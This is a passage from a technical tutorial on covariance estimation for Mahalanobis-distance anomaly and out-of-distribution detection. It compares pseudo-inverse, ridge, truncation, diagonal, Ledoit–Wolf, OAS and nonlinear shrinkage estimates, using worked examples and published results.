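For p = 10 and n = 30, this gives the earlier average of 16.6. When n and p are large, it is close to p/(1 − p/n), which gives the last column of the table. Σ cancels out, so the inflation is the same for every Σ, even a well-conditioned one. Holgersson and Dai prove that the limit p/(1 − p/n) also holds for non-Gaussian data with finite fourth moments.

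If estimation merely multiplied every score by a constant, we could multiply the threshold by the same constant and lose nothing. For this reason the Hartlap factor cannot improve a detector's ranking of observations. But estimation also scatters the scores. Consider anomalies with the same covariance as the normal data but with their mean at a true squared distance δ² from μ. From Holgersson and Dai's limits, their average score exceeds the average normal score by about

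δ²/√(2p) × √(1 − p/n)

standard deviations of the normal scores. The first factor is the separation with a known Σ. The second is the price of estimating it: 29% of the separation is lost at p/n = 0.5 and 68% at p/n = 0.9.

### A simulation with 2,000 features

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured these effects for numbers of features and observations typical of image classifiers. The ResNet-101 network has 2,048 features in the layer they used, and the CIFAR-10 image dataset has 5,000 training images per class. In the simulation, they drew n training and n test observations from a Gaussian with independent features of variance 1, and estimated the mean and covariance from the training set alone. They generated out-of-distribution (OOD) data by shifting the mean by a distance r.

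With 2,000 features and n = 5,000, they concluded that the detector could recognize OOD observations only if their distance d exceeded about 62. With n = 20,000, this threshold fell to about 50. The estimated covariance inflates these distances. It places the average normal observation at about 58 with n = 5,000 and about 47 with n = 20,000, while the true covariance would place it at about 45.

Maciejewski and colleagues then set r to 8 and compared the OOD and test scores using Welch's t statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The statistic rose from 39 at n = 5,000 to 154 at n = 50,000, which they took as evidence that larger training sets separate the groups much better. However, the number of test observations also grew tenfold, and this raises the statistic by shrinking the standard error. If each group had n observations, the separation rose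 from 0.78 to 0.97 standard deviations of the individual scores. The formula above gives 0.78 and 0.99.

Knowing Σ exactly would raise the separation only to 1.01. A detector with the true covariance would rank a random OOD observation above a random normal one about 76% of the time, compared with about 71% for a detector trained on 5,000 observations. So the paper probably blames estimation too much. A shift of 8 is hard to detect among 2,000 noisy features even with perfect estimates. With r = 32, δ² is sixteen times larger and the groups are far apart despite the estimation errors, which matches the simulation.

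A second experiment used two normal classes and a covariance matrix that pooled their deviations. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. With 10,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis detector came close to the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with that around its neighbours. With 1,000 points per class and 2,000 features, the Mahalanobis detector fell to about 50%, while the Local Outlier Factor stayed above 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the Local Outlier Factor because it relies on straight-line distances, which are the right distances when Σ = I. More fundamentally, the covariance matrix in this last case had no inverse, because estimating two class means from 2,000 points meant that at most 1,998 of its 2,000 eigenvalues could be nonzero.

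### Fewer observations than features

The deviations of the n reference observations from x̄ add up to zero, so each is determined by the others. They therefore span a space of at most n − 1 dimensions, and S has zero variance in every direction perpendicular to that space. The rank of S, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is then at most n − 1. If n ≤ p, at least one eigenvalue is zero, S is singular, and the formula for d² divides by zero.

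A zero eigenvalue of S can mean that the features obey an exact rule, or that the sample is too small to show how they vary. S is the same in both cases, but any deviation along the corresponding eigenvector is a serious anomaly in the first and may be normal in the second.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a small sample hurts detection. Their detector looks for out-of-domain (OOD) requests, which a chatbot doesn't handle, using 768 features from a language model fine-tuned on five examples of each kind of request. With a covariance matrix S computed from 60 examples, which has rank at most 59, the AUROC was 85%. With the same kind of network and S computed from about 30,000 examples, it rose to 98.9%. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal requests, the share of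 OOD requests accepted fell from 75% to 5%, so the features already carried enough information to detect most OOD requests. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, when S was still singular, so a useful detector doesn't need a full-rank S.

For example, suppose the reference points are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Three points in the plane can give a covariance matrix of rank 2, but these lie on a line, so their covariance matrix S is singular, as it always is when n ≤ p. Their mean is (0, 0), and every entry of S is 1. S has eigenvalue 2 along the line and 0 perpendicular to it. The query to score is (1, −1), whose displacement from the mean is perpendicular to the line.

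The standard substitute for a missing inverse is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, S⁺, which replaces each nonzero eigenvalue with its reciprocal and leaves the zeros unchanged. With S⁺, the query scores 0, the lowest possible score and the same as the mean's, even though it breaks a pattern that all the reference points follow.

Another substitute is a ridge, which replaces S with S + kI to add a small constant k to every eigenvalue. The query's score is then 2/k, which is 20 for a ridge of 0.1 and 2,000 for a ridge of 0.001. With a threshold of 22, only the smaller ridge raises an alarm. The reference scores don't help in choosing between the ridges, since the score of (1, 1) is 0.95 with a ridge of 0.1 and 1.00 with a ridge of 0.001.

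| Treatment of S | d² of (1, 1) | d² of (5, 5) | d² of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Ridge of 0.1 | 0.95 | 23.8 | 20 |
| Ridge of 0.001 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 2,000 |
| Top principal direction only | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Diagonal covariance | 2 | 50 | 2 |

The size of the ridge can change which of two queries looks more anomalous. The point (5, 5), which follows the pattern but lies far out, scores higher than (1, −1) with a ridge of 0.1 and far lower with a ridge of 0.001.

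### Why every reference point gets the same score

Pires and Branco (2024) prove in *Surprising geometrical properties of high-dimension low-sample size data with devastating consequences* that the pseudo-inverse gives every reference point the same squared distance, (n − 1)²/n, if p ≥ n − 1 and the points are in general position. General position means that the deviations span as many directions as they can. Data with continuous features satisfy this with probability 1, but the three points on a line do not.

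For the proof, let X be the n-by-p matrix whose rows are the deviations from x̄, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). The squared distances of the reference points are the diagonal entries of

XS⁺Xᵀ = (n − 1)P, where P = X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ

The matrix P is the perpendicular projection onto the column space of X, the set of all combinations of its columns. Each column adds up to zero because the deviations do, so this space lies inside the (n − 1)-dimensional space of all lists of n numbers that add up to zero. In general position X has rank n − 1, so the two spaces are equal. Projecting a list onto this space means subtracting its average from every entry. Therefore

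P = I − 11ᵀ/n

where 1 is a column of n ones. Every diagonal entry of P is 1 − 1/n, and every squared distance is (n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n.

With 30 observations and 100 features, every reference point gets the maximum reference score, 28.03, however far out it lies, so the scores no longer depend on the measurements. Pires and Branco show that the squared distance between any two reference points is also constant, at 2(n − 1). This already holds at p = n − 1, where S still has an inverse, so being able to invert S doesn't prove that the distances are meaningful.

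Nor do the reference scores indicate how new observations will score. *Reviving pseudo-inverses* (2024) notes that even for Gaussian data, the moments of S⁺ are unavailable unless Σ is proportional to the identity matrix. In that special case, when p > n, a new normal observation scores on average

(n + 1)(n − 1)²/(n(p − n))

With 30 reference observations, new normal observations score on average 869 with 31 features, 87 with 40 and 12 with 100, while the reference points all score 28.03. The pseudo-inverse is most erratic when there are just a few more features than observations, because some of the covariance matrix's nonzero eigenvalues are then tiny. With many more features than observations, most of a new observation's deviation lies in directions that the pseudo-inverse leaves out, so a new normal observation scores lower than the reference points. A threshold taken from the reference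 scores would therefore be far too low with 31 features and far too high with 100.

### What each simple remedy discards

The pseudo-inverse is hard to recommend for detecting novelty because it discards every direction in which the reference sample did not vary. With 60 observations and 768 features, it ignores at least 709 directions, and a deviation spread evenly over all 768 would have 92% of its squared length in those 709. The pseudo-inverse also keeps the smallest nonzero eigenvalues, which are the least reliable.

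A fixed ridge keeps every direction and limits how much each can contribute to the distance. At p/n = 0.9 with Σ = I, a ridge of 0.1 reduces the condition number from 1,440 to 38. *COMBOOD* (2026), a paper on OOD images, explains that a ridge of zero gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, while a very large ridge gives a distance proportional to Euclidean distance. Between these extremes, the ridge is in effect a guess about the variance in directions that the data do not cover.

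The ridge also makes d² depend on the units of measurement. If we record the second feature of the three points in units ten times smaller, the points become (−1, −10), (0, 0) and (1, 10), and the query becomes (1, −10). With a ridge of 0.1, the query's score changes from 20 to 41. Using the pseudo-inverse or keeping only the top principal directions also makes the score depend on units. Standardizing the features first removes this dependence, but the score can still change if we replace the features with linear combinations of them.

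Truncation keeps only the top principal directions and discards the low-variance ones, whether or not their eigenvalues are zero. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) use truncation in *ReMaD* to detect OOD images with large pretrained networks. They argue that such a network has many features that are barely used for a new set of images, and that dividing by the resulting near-zero eigenvalues magnifies noise. Their method keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the eigenvalues fall off slowly. It beat both straight-line distance and ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

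Truncation is safe only if anomalies are visible in the directions that remain. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the first direction accounts for 95% of the variance. ReMaD's rule would keep that direction and drop the other. The observation (2, −2), which scores 80 with the full covariance, would then score 0. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) finds that low-variance directions can carry much of the signal for detecting anomalies in neural networks too.

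Pires and Branco make a good case for truncation when n is very small. They simulated Gaussian data resembling a group of 40 colon tumours with 2,000 gene measurements each, and ran eight outlier detectors on it at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. ROBPCA and SIGN1, two methods that search for extreme projections in all n − 1 available dimensions, flagged 28% and 45% of the normal observations. The Mahalanobis distance on a few leading principal components flagged 3%, and it detected an outlier created by adding 3 to every measurement of one observation 73% of the time. As a rule of thumb, they suggest keeping at most n/10 components, or four for 40 observations.

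A diagonal covariance keeps the variances of the features and sets every other entry of S to zero, so d² becomes the sum of the squared standardized deviations. The estimate is very stable. For Gaussian data with n = 30, a new normal observation scores 1.11p on average, for any number of features p. But because the detector ignores correlations, it can no longer detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the three-point example, it gives the query (1, −1) the same score as the reference point (1, 1).

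In another simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, 1,000 of the 2,000 features had pairwise correlations of 0.5 in the normal data, while all features were uncorrelated in the OOD data. With n = 20,000 and a shift of 8, the loss of these correlations raised the t statistic from 95 to 1,278, or from about 1 standard deviation of separation to 13. A diagonal covariance with the correct variances would separate the same two groups by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

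Results on real network features are less clear. Maciejewski and colleagues compared straight-line distance, a diagonal covariance and two kinds of full covariance on two image classifiers. In all four tests with real photographs as OOD data, a distance that ignores correlations had the best AUROC of these. Straight-line distance was best in three tests, but in the fourth it scored 75% against 86% for the diagonal covariance. Ignoring correlations could make detection worse on images of random noise. On one classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the diagonal covariance accepted 54% of the noise images, while both full covariances rejected all of them.

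Talur and colleagues compared three of the remedies. Their ridge estimate was 0.9S + 0.1λ̄I, where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue of S. Apart from an overall scale, this is the same as adding λ̄/9 to the diagonal of S, so the ridge adjusts to the scale of the features. The table gives the AUROC in percent. Wherever S is singular, the pseudo-inverse replaces S⁻¹.

| Dataset | Observations for 768 features | S unmodified | Diagonal | Ridge |
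|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 |

With 60 observations or fewer, the diagonal covariance and the ridge are far better than the pseudo-inverse and differ from each other by at most half a point. The correlations in S are apparently too noisy at this size to help much. At 1,500 observations, the unmodified S does as well as the ridge, and the diagonal covariance is slightly behind both. The pseudo-inverse did surprisingly well with 750 observations, which is close to the number of features, where it should be most erratic. The most likely explanation is that the OOD requests in this dataset are far enough from the normal ones to stand out even with a poor covariance estimate.

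The ridge was best or within 0.3 points of the best in every row. Talur and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 throughout, but the right weight depends on p/n and the true eigenvalues, and can be estimated from the data.

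## Shrinkage estimators from Ledoit–Wolf to nonlinear shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with a weighted average of S and a simpler matrix, the target. Talur and colleagues gave the target a weight of 0.1 for every dataset. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) derives a formula that computes the weight from the data. *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2020) lists uses of the formula outside statistics, including cancer research, speech recognition, detecting damage to bridges and a video game controlled with a skateboard. The formula is designed to estimate Σ accurately, but an accurate estimate does not always make a good detector.

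### Deriving the weight

Ledoit and Wolf take the mean as known and subtract it, so that S is the average of the n matrices xₖxₖᵀ. They measure the size of a matrix A by its squared Frobenius norm, divided by p so that the identity matrix has size 1:

‖A‖² = tr(AAᵀ)/p

This is the sum of the squared entries of A, divided by p. The loss of an estimate Σ* is ‖Σ* − Σ‖², and the aim is to find the lowest expected loss among estimates of the form

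Σ* = wνI + (1 − w)S

where w is the weight of the target and ν is the variance that the target assigns to every direction.

The error Σ* − Σ is the sum of w(νI − Σ) and (1 − w)(S − Σ). Since S equals Σ on average, the cross term between the two parts averages to zero, and the expected loss is

w²‖Σ − νI‖² + (1 − w)² E‖S − Σ‖²

The error consists of bias from the target and sampling error from S. The best ν is the average variance, m = tr(Σ)/p, because it brings νI as close as possible to Σ. Let α² = ‖Σ − mI‖² be the squared error of the target and β² = E‖S − Σ‖² the expected squared error of S. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wα² = (1 − w)β², so w = β²/(α² + β²).

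The denominator has a meaning of its own. Let δ² = E‖S − mI‖² be the expected squared distance from S to the target. The cross term vanishes here too, so δ² = α² + β², and the best estimate is

Σ* = (β²/δ²) mI + (α²/δ²) S

The shrinkage estimator's expected loss is α²β²/δ², which is below both α² and β². Compared with using S alone, shrinkage reduces the expected loss by a fraction β²/δ², which is also the weight on the target.

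Every direction is an eigenvector of mI, so Σ* has the same eigenvectors as S. An eigenvalue λ of S becomes wm + (1 − w)λ. With w = 0.5, every eigenvalue moves halfway to the mean. This counteracts the excess spread of the sample eigenvalues described in the previous section. α² is the variance of the true eigenvalues around their mean, and δ² is the same quantity for the sample eigenvalues, so their difference, β², measures the spread added by sampling.

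The eigenvalues of Σ* are less spread out than the true ones. Their variance around m is α²(α²/δ²), compared with α² for the true eigenvalues. Ledoit and Wolf explain that this is deliberate, because the eigenvectors of S are wrong. The direction with the smallest sample variance is a mixture of low-variance and high-variance directions, so its true variance is larger than the smallest true eigenvalue.

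### Estimating the weight from the data

The quantities m, α², β² and δ² all depend on the unknown Σ, but each is a single number and much easier to estimate than a whole matrix. The estimates of m and δ² simply replace Σ by S:

m̂ = tr(S)/p and δ̂² = ‖S − m̂I‖²

For β², note that each xₖxₖᵀ is a very noisy estimate of Σ and S is the average of n of them. The scatter of the individual matrices around S therefore shows how far S itself is likely to be from Σ:

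β̂² = (1/n²) Σₖ ‖xₖxₖᵀ − S‖²

One factor of 1/n averages the squared deviations, and the other reflects the smaller error of an average of n terms. In the rare case that β̂² exceeds δ̂², it is set to δ̂². Then α̂² = δ̂² − β̂². The 2020 review prints 1/n instead of 1/n² in the formula for β̂², which makes β̂² n times too large and usually leaves only the target.

The shrinkage weight can be calculated by hand for the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). With the mean known to be (0, 0), every entry of S is 2/3, so m̂ = 2/3 and δ̂² = 4/9. The squared deviations of the three matrices from S are 2/9, 8/9 and 2/9. Their sum is 4/3, and dividing by 3² gives β̂² = 4/27. The weight is then (4/27)/(4/9) = 1/3. Shrinkage raises the variance perpendicular to the line through the points from 0 to 2/9. The query (1, −1) scores 0 with a pseudo-inverse and 9 after shrinkage, when the reference point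 (1, 1) scores 1.8.

Ledoit and Wolf prove that when p and n grow together with p/n bounded, the estimated weight does as well as the ideal one, and no other combination of I and S has a lower expected loss. The proof does not assume Gaussian data, but it does require that extreme values not be too common. Even with only 20 features and 40 observations, shrinkage reduced the loss in simulations by 49.3%, close to the theoretical 50%. It also beat S in every situation they tried.

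### A case with 100 features and 50 observations

Suppose the data are Gaussian with a known mean, p = 100 and n = 50. Half of the true eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1. The average variance m is 1, and α² = 0.9² = 0.81. For Gaussian data, the error of S is

β² = (tr(Σ)² + tr(Σ²))/(pn) = (10,000 + 181)/5,000 ≈ 2.04

so δ² ≈ 2.85 and the target's weight is 2.04/2.85 ≈ 0.72. The expected loss falls from 2.04 for S to 0.58 for Σ*. The target alone, which ignores the data apart from their average variance, would have a loss of 0.81.

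S has 50 zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. In Σ* these eigenvalues become 0.72, and the largest eigenvalue falls from about 7.7 to about 2.9. The condition number of Σ* is therefore about 4, lower than the true value of 19. In Ledoit and Wolf's simulations, too, Σ* always had a lower condition number than Σ, and S always had a higher one.

Σ* underweights deviations along low-variance directions, which is a drawback for a detector. Half of the true variances are 0.1, but no direction has an estimated variance below 0.72. A deviation along a direction with true variance 0.1 should add ten times its squared length to d². With Σ* it adds at most 1.4 times, so its contribution is at least seven times too low.

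The table shows how this affects detection of an anomaly whose mean is shifted from the true mean by a squared distance of 10 along a narrow direction. It gives the average amount the shift adds to the score, both directly and in standard deviations of the normal scores. The figures for the shrinkage estimates are large-sample approximations from random-matrix theory.

| Matrix used for the score | Loss as an estimate of Σ | Added to the score | Separation |
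|---|---|---|---|
| True Σ | 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| Ledoit–Wolf, weight 0.72 | 0.58 | 13.6 | 0.72 |
| Shrinkage with weight 0.1 | 1.66 | 88 | 1.12 |
| Target alone (straight-line distance) | 0.81 | 10 | 0.53 |

The Ledoit–Wolf detector is only slightly better than straight-line distance here. A weight of 0.1 gives nearly three times the loss but detects this anomaly clearly better. If the shift is instead along a wide direction, a weight of 0.72 works better, with a separation of 0.50 compared with 0.35 for a weight of 0.1. But the main reason to use the Mahalanobis distance is to catch deviations in narrow directions.

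The Ledoit–Wolf weight minimizes the error in Σ, but not the error in Σ⁻¹, which is used to compute d², or the number of detection errors. An error of 0.6 in an eigenvalue adds the same amount to the loss whether the true value is 1.9 or 0.1, but it changes the score far more when the true value is 0.1. This may help explain why a fixed weight of 0.1 did so well in the experiments of Talur and colleagues. If a few known anomalies are available, it makes sense to try several weights on them, starting with the Ledoit–Wolf weight.

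### Other targets

A multiple of the identity matrix is a natural target when nothing is known about Σ. With better information, a different target can bring the estimate closer to Σ without adding many parameters. The 2020 review describes three targets for stock returns:

- One common variance and one common covariance, which takes two parameters.
- A separate variance for each stock and one common correlation, which takes p + 1 parameters.
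- A model in which stocks move together only through their exposure to the overall market, which takes 2p + 1 parameters.

For any of these, the best weight is approximately (π − ρ)/(nγ). Here π measures the sampling error of S, ρ measures how much the errors of the target and S covary, and γ is the squared distance between the true covariance and the matrix that the target estimates. The weight rises when S is noisy or the target is nearly right, and falls when the target shares the errors of S and so adds little information. In a test that built stock portfolios with simulated forecasting skill, all the improved estimates beat S. Common correlation tended to do best with up to 100 stocks, and the market model with 225 or more.

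The choice of target determines which correlations shrinkage weakens, and this changes a detector's scores. For the two standardized features with correlation 0.9, a weight of 0.2 on the identity matrix reduces the correlation to 0.72 and lowers the score of the unusual combination (2, −2) from 80 to 29. A common-correlation target would leave the score at 80, because two features have only one correlation and the target would match it. With many features, such a target would preserve the average correlation and weaken only the differences between pairs.

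Apart from an overall scale, the Ledoit–Wolf estimate is the sample covariance plus a ridge of size mβ²/α², or about 2.5 in the case with 100 features. Like other ridge estimates, it therefore depends on the units of measurement. If the features are standardized first, the target keeps each feature's variance and only the correlations shrink.

### Oracle approximating shrinkage

Chen, Wiesel, Eldar and Hero (2010), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, keep the Ledoit–Wolf target but assume Gaussian data. Under this assumption, β² depends on Σ only through tr(Σ) and tr(Σ²), so it does not have to be estimated from the scatter of individual observations. The best weight could be calculated directly if these two traces were known. Statisticians call an estimate that uses such unavailable information an oracle.

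The oracle approximating shrinkage estimator, or OAS, gets close to this weight by iteration. It starts with a guess at Σ, computes the weight that would be best if the guess were right, shrinks S by that weight and uses the result as the next guess. The process converges to a weight with an explicit formula:

w = ((1 − 2/p) tr(S²) + tr(S)²) / ((n + 1 − 2/p)(tr(S²) − tr(S)²/p))

with a maximum of 1. In the case with 100 features and 50 observations, typical values of the traces give a weight of about 0.72, the same as before. For the three points on a line, OAS gives 2/3 where Ledoit–Wolf gives 1/3. Chen and colleagues found its main advantage in simulations with n much smaller than p, where estimates of β² from individual observations are noisy.

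OAS estimates the same weight more accurately, so it cannot fix the mismatch between the loss and the detector's purpose. For the query (1, −1), its larger weight halves the score from 9 to 4.5. OAS also depends more heavily on the Gaussian assumption. When the data are heavy-tailed, S can be much noisier than the Gaussian formula implies, and OAS then shrinks too little.

### Adjusting each eigenvalue separately

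Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way to the mean. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of S but lets each eigenvalue move by its own amount. Ledoit and Wolf show that, for an eigenvector uᵢ of S, the replacement eigenvalue that minimizes the error in Σ is

dᵢ = uᵢᵀΣuᵢ

This is the true variance along the sample's own principal direction. It generally differs from the true eigenvalue, which belongs to a different direction.

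Since Σ is unknown, dᵢ must be estimated. The most intuitive method, which a referee suggested for the 2012 paper, leaves out one observation at a time, finds the principal directions of the rest and measures how far the omitted observation lies along each. The average squared deviation along the i-th direction estimates dᵢ. This estimate avoids the overfitting in S because each observation is measured along directions computed without it. The method came second in the paper's simulations but requires n separate decompositions.

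The main method of the 2012 paper uses random-matrix theory instead. It searches for a set of true eigenvalues that would produce the observed sample eigenvalues, then computes the dᵢ from them. It needs specialized optimization software and covers only p < n. The later analytical version works directly from the sample eigenvalues. With c = p/n, f the density of the sample eigenvalues and H its Hilbert transform, Ledoit and Wolf replace λ by

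d(λ) = λ / ([πcλf(λ)]² + [1 − c − πcλH(λ)]²)

The Hilbert transform H(λ) is 1/π times the integral of f(t)/(t − λ) over t. It is positive when more eigenvalues lie just above λ than just below it, and eigenvalues farther from λ affect it less. A cluster just above λ therefore makes the denominator smaller and raises the eigenvalue, while a cluster just below lowers it. When c is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1 and the eigenvalues hardly change.

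The sample eigenvalues are separate points and have no density, so the method first smooths them. It spreads each eigenvalue over an interval whose width is proportional to the eigenvalue and to n^(−1/3), then computes f and H from the smoothed curve. The calculation takes 20 to 30 lines of code, is typically 1,000 times faster than the earlier methods, and can handle 10,000 features. When p exceeds n, a separate formula assigns the same positive value to all the zero eigenvalues.

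In an example with 4,000 features and 18,000 observations, 2,500 of the true eigenvalues are 0.8 and 1,500 are 2, so their mean is 1.25. A sample eigenvalue of 1.1 most likely belongs to the cluster at 0.8. Nonlinear shrinkage moves it down towards that cluster, while linear shrinkage moves it up towards 1.25.

### When nonlinear shrinkage is better

The table shows simulation results from the 2012 paper and the analytical paper. A score of 0% means no improvement on S, and 100% means the best possible result for an estimate that keeps the eigenvectors of S. "Clustered" means that 20% of the true eigenvalues are 1, 40% are 3 and 40% are 10.

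| True eigenvalues | p | n | Loss | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 100 | 300 | Error in Σ | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Clustered | 100 | 300 | Error in Σ | 67.7% | 97.7% |
| Clustered | 200 | 600 | Minimum variance | 50% | 97% |
| Clustered | 10,000 | 30,000 | Minimum variance | 49.7% | 99.9% |
| Even spread from 1 to 10 | 200 | 600 | Minimum variance | 83% | 98% |

Nonlinear shrinkage improves most on linear shrinkage when the true eigenvalues form separate clusters and there are enough data to distinguish the clusters. When the eigenvalues are all similar, the best adjustment is nearly linear, so linear shrinkage comes close to it. Linear shrinkage also does well when p/n is high. In simulations with more features than observations, both methods achieved at least 96% of the possible reduction in the error in estimating Σ. As a rule of thumb, the 2020 review recommends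 nonlinear shrinkage when p and n are both above 50, since it then has little downside.

The minimum-variance loss is more relevant to detection than the error in estimating Σ. It measures the true variance of a portfolio chosen to minimize risk under an estimated covariance matrix. Detecting a shift in one known direction is the same mathematical problem, because it requires a combination of features that responds to the shift and otherwise varies as little as possible.

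Across 144 scenarios with 50 to 200 features and p/n from 0.2 to 0.8, Ledoit and Wolf found that S gave a portfolio standard deviation 1.45 times the best achievable, compared with 1.07 times for linear shrinkage and 1.01 times for nonlinear shrinkage. For the detector, these ratios correspond to losing about 31%, 7% and 1% of the separation between normal and shifted observations. They are only a rough guide to the Mahalanobis distance, which depends on all directions at once. Under this loss, linear shrinkage can even do worse than S when p/n is low, although it always had a smaller error in Σ than S.

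### How the choice of loss changes the eigenvalues

Ledoit and Wolf (2021), in *Shrinkage estimation of large covariance matrices*, compare the best eigenvalues under a dozen losses. The best eigenvalue is uᵢᵀΣuᵢ for both the error in Σ and the minimum-variance loss. For the error in Σ⁻¹, it is 1/(uᵢᵀΣ⁻¹uᵢ), which is never larger and can be much smaller.

The case with 100 features and 50 observations gives an idea of the size of the difference. Along a direction in which S has zero variance, about 81% of the squared length lies in the narrow true directions and 19% in the wide ones. The best variance to assign to such a direction depends on the loss:

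| Quantity whose error is minimized | Variance assigned |
|---|---|
| Σ, with linear shrinkage | 0.72 |
| Σ, with nonlinear shrinkage | 0.44 |
| The matrix logarithm of Σ | 0.17 |
| Σ⁻¹ | 0.12 |
| Σ⁻¹Σ*, compared with I | 0.10 |

Nonlinear shrinkage in its standard form therefore recovers only part of the sensitivity that linear shrinkage loses. Its value of 0.44 is the true average variance along these directions, so normal observations will score as expected there. The lower values give more weight to the narrow directions, but they also make the scores of normal observations higher and more variable. The last loss in the table emphasizes accuracy along the smallest principal directions of Σ.

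Inverting the best estimate of Σ does not give the best estimate of Σ⁻¹, even when both use the same eigenvectors. The 2012 paper gives a formula for estimating Σ⁻¹ directly, which clearly beat inverting the nonlinear estimate of Σ in the paper's simulations. Because d² is computed from Σ⁻¹, the direct estimate seems the more natural choice for a detector, though the simulations measured the error in Σ⁻¹ and not how well a detector finds anomalies.

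### Recalibrating the threshold

The F and Beta distributions from the section on thresholds apply to scores computed with S, but not to scores computed with Σ*, because Σ* is biased and its errors have a different distribution. There is no simple replacement, because the distribution of a new normal observation's score now depends on the unknown eigenvalues of Σ as well as on n and p, whereas with S and Gaussian data it depends only on n and p.

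In the case with 100 features and 50 observations, new normal observations score about 96 on average, close to the 100 that the true covariance would give. But their scores vary more, with a standard deviation of about 19 instead of 14, so about 5% of them exceed 129.6, the chi-squared cutoff for a 2.5% false-alarm rate. If all the true variances were equal, the ideal weight would be 1 and this cutoff would give a false-alarm rate of exactly 2.5%.

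Using the reference scores to set the threshold is much worse. They average only about 62, because Σ* was estimated from the same observations. Their 97.5% quantile is about 77, and a threshold there would flag roughly 84% of new normal observations.

The held-out and conformal thresholds described earlier still work, as long as the calibration observations play no part in estimating the mean, the covariance or the weight. When there are too few observations to hold any out, a correction to the reference scores is possible. If a reference observation scores r, its score without its own contribution to S would be about

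r / (1 − (1 − w)r/n)

This treats the mean, the weight and the target as fixed. For r = 62, w = 0.72 and n = 50 it gives about 95, close to the average for new observations. An exact leave-one-out score requires recomputing the weight for each omitted observation, which takes little computation for linear shrinkage.

### Detecting defects from small image sets

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features for Anomaly Detection*, used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to inspect manufactured goods. Their features were the internal activations of a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. For each type of product, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of defect-free images, using the Ledoit–Wolf covariance, and scored new images by their Mahalanobis distance from it.

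Their benchmark, MVTec AD, has 15 categories of objects and materials, with between 60 and 391 normal training images each. The last layer of the network has 1,792 features, so S is singular in every category. Without further training of the network, the detector reached an average AUROC of 95.8%, higher than the best published methods at the time. That figure depends on the features as well as the covariance estimate, so it does not show how much shrinkage contributed. Rippel and colleagues also found that the directions with little variance in normal images were crucial for recognizing defects. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage raises the variances in these directions by the largest proportion, so a smaller shrinkage weight might have worked even better.

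Later image detectors have mostly used simpler remedies. PaDiM, from the same year, fits a separate Gaussian at each position in the image and adds a fixed 0.01 to the diagonal of each covariance matrix. In 2026, COMBOOD used a ridge and ReMaD used truncation. All these methods assume the reference images are normal. Shrinkage offers little protection if some are not, because a single extreme image can inflate both S and the average variance in the target.

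## Robust estimation when the reference data contain outliers

Outliers in the reference sample lower their own scores by distorting x̄ and S. For example, a single feature might have ten reference values, the numbers 1 to 8 and two bad readings of 50. The mean is 13.6 and the standard deviation is 19.3, so each 50 lies only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. The bad readings would still score 1.9 if they were both a million. The eight good values alone have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.45, which puts 50 about 18.6 standard deviations away.

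Statisticians call it masking when outliers distort the estimates so much that the outliers no longer look unusual. Scoring each observation against all the others does not prevent masking. If we leave out one of the two values of 50, the other still inflates the standard deviation, and the omitted value scores 2.6.

The opposite error is swamping, in which bad observations distort the fit so that good ones look unusual. Both errors can happen at once. Suppose a large Gaussian sample has ten features, and a fifth of its observations lie at one very distant point. Each outlier has a d² of 4, while the good observations average 11.5. With the chi-squared cutoff of 20.5, the detector flags none of the outliers and about 6.3% of the good observations, instead of the intended 2.5%.

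Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, demonstrate masking in chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Using only malic acid and proline, the classical distances show three mild outliers and the robust distances show eight. A few wines also produce a classical correlation of −0.37 between these two measurements, while the robust estimate is a negligible 0.10. With all 13 measurements, seven wines stand out clearly in the robust distances, but the classical distances flag none.

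### The minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, uses the h observations out of n whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The mean of this subset estimates μ, and its covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, estimates Σ. With one feature, the determinant is the variance, so for the ten values above and h = 8, the subset is 1 to 8.

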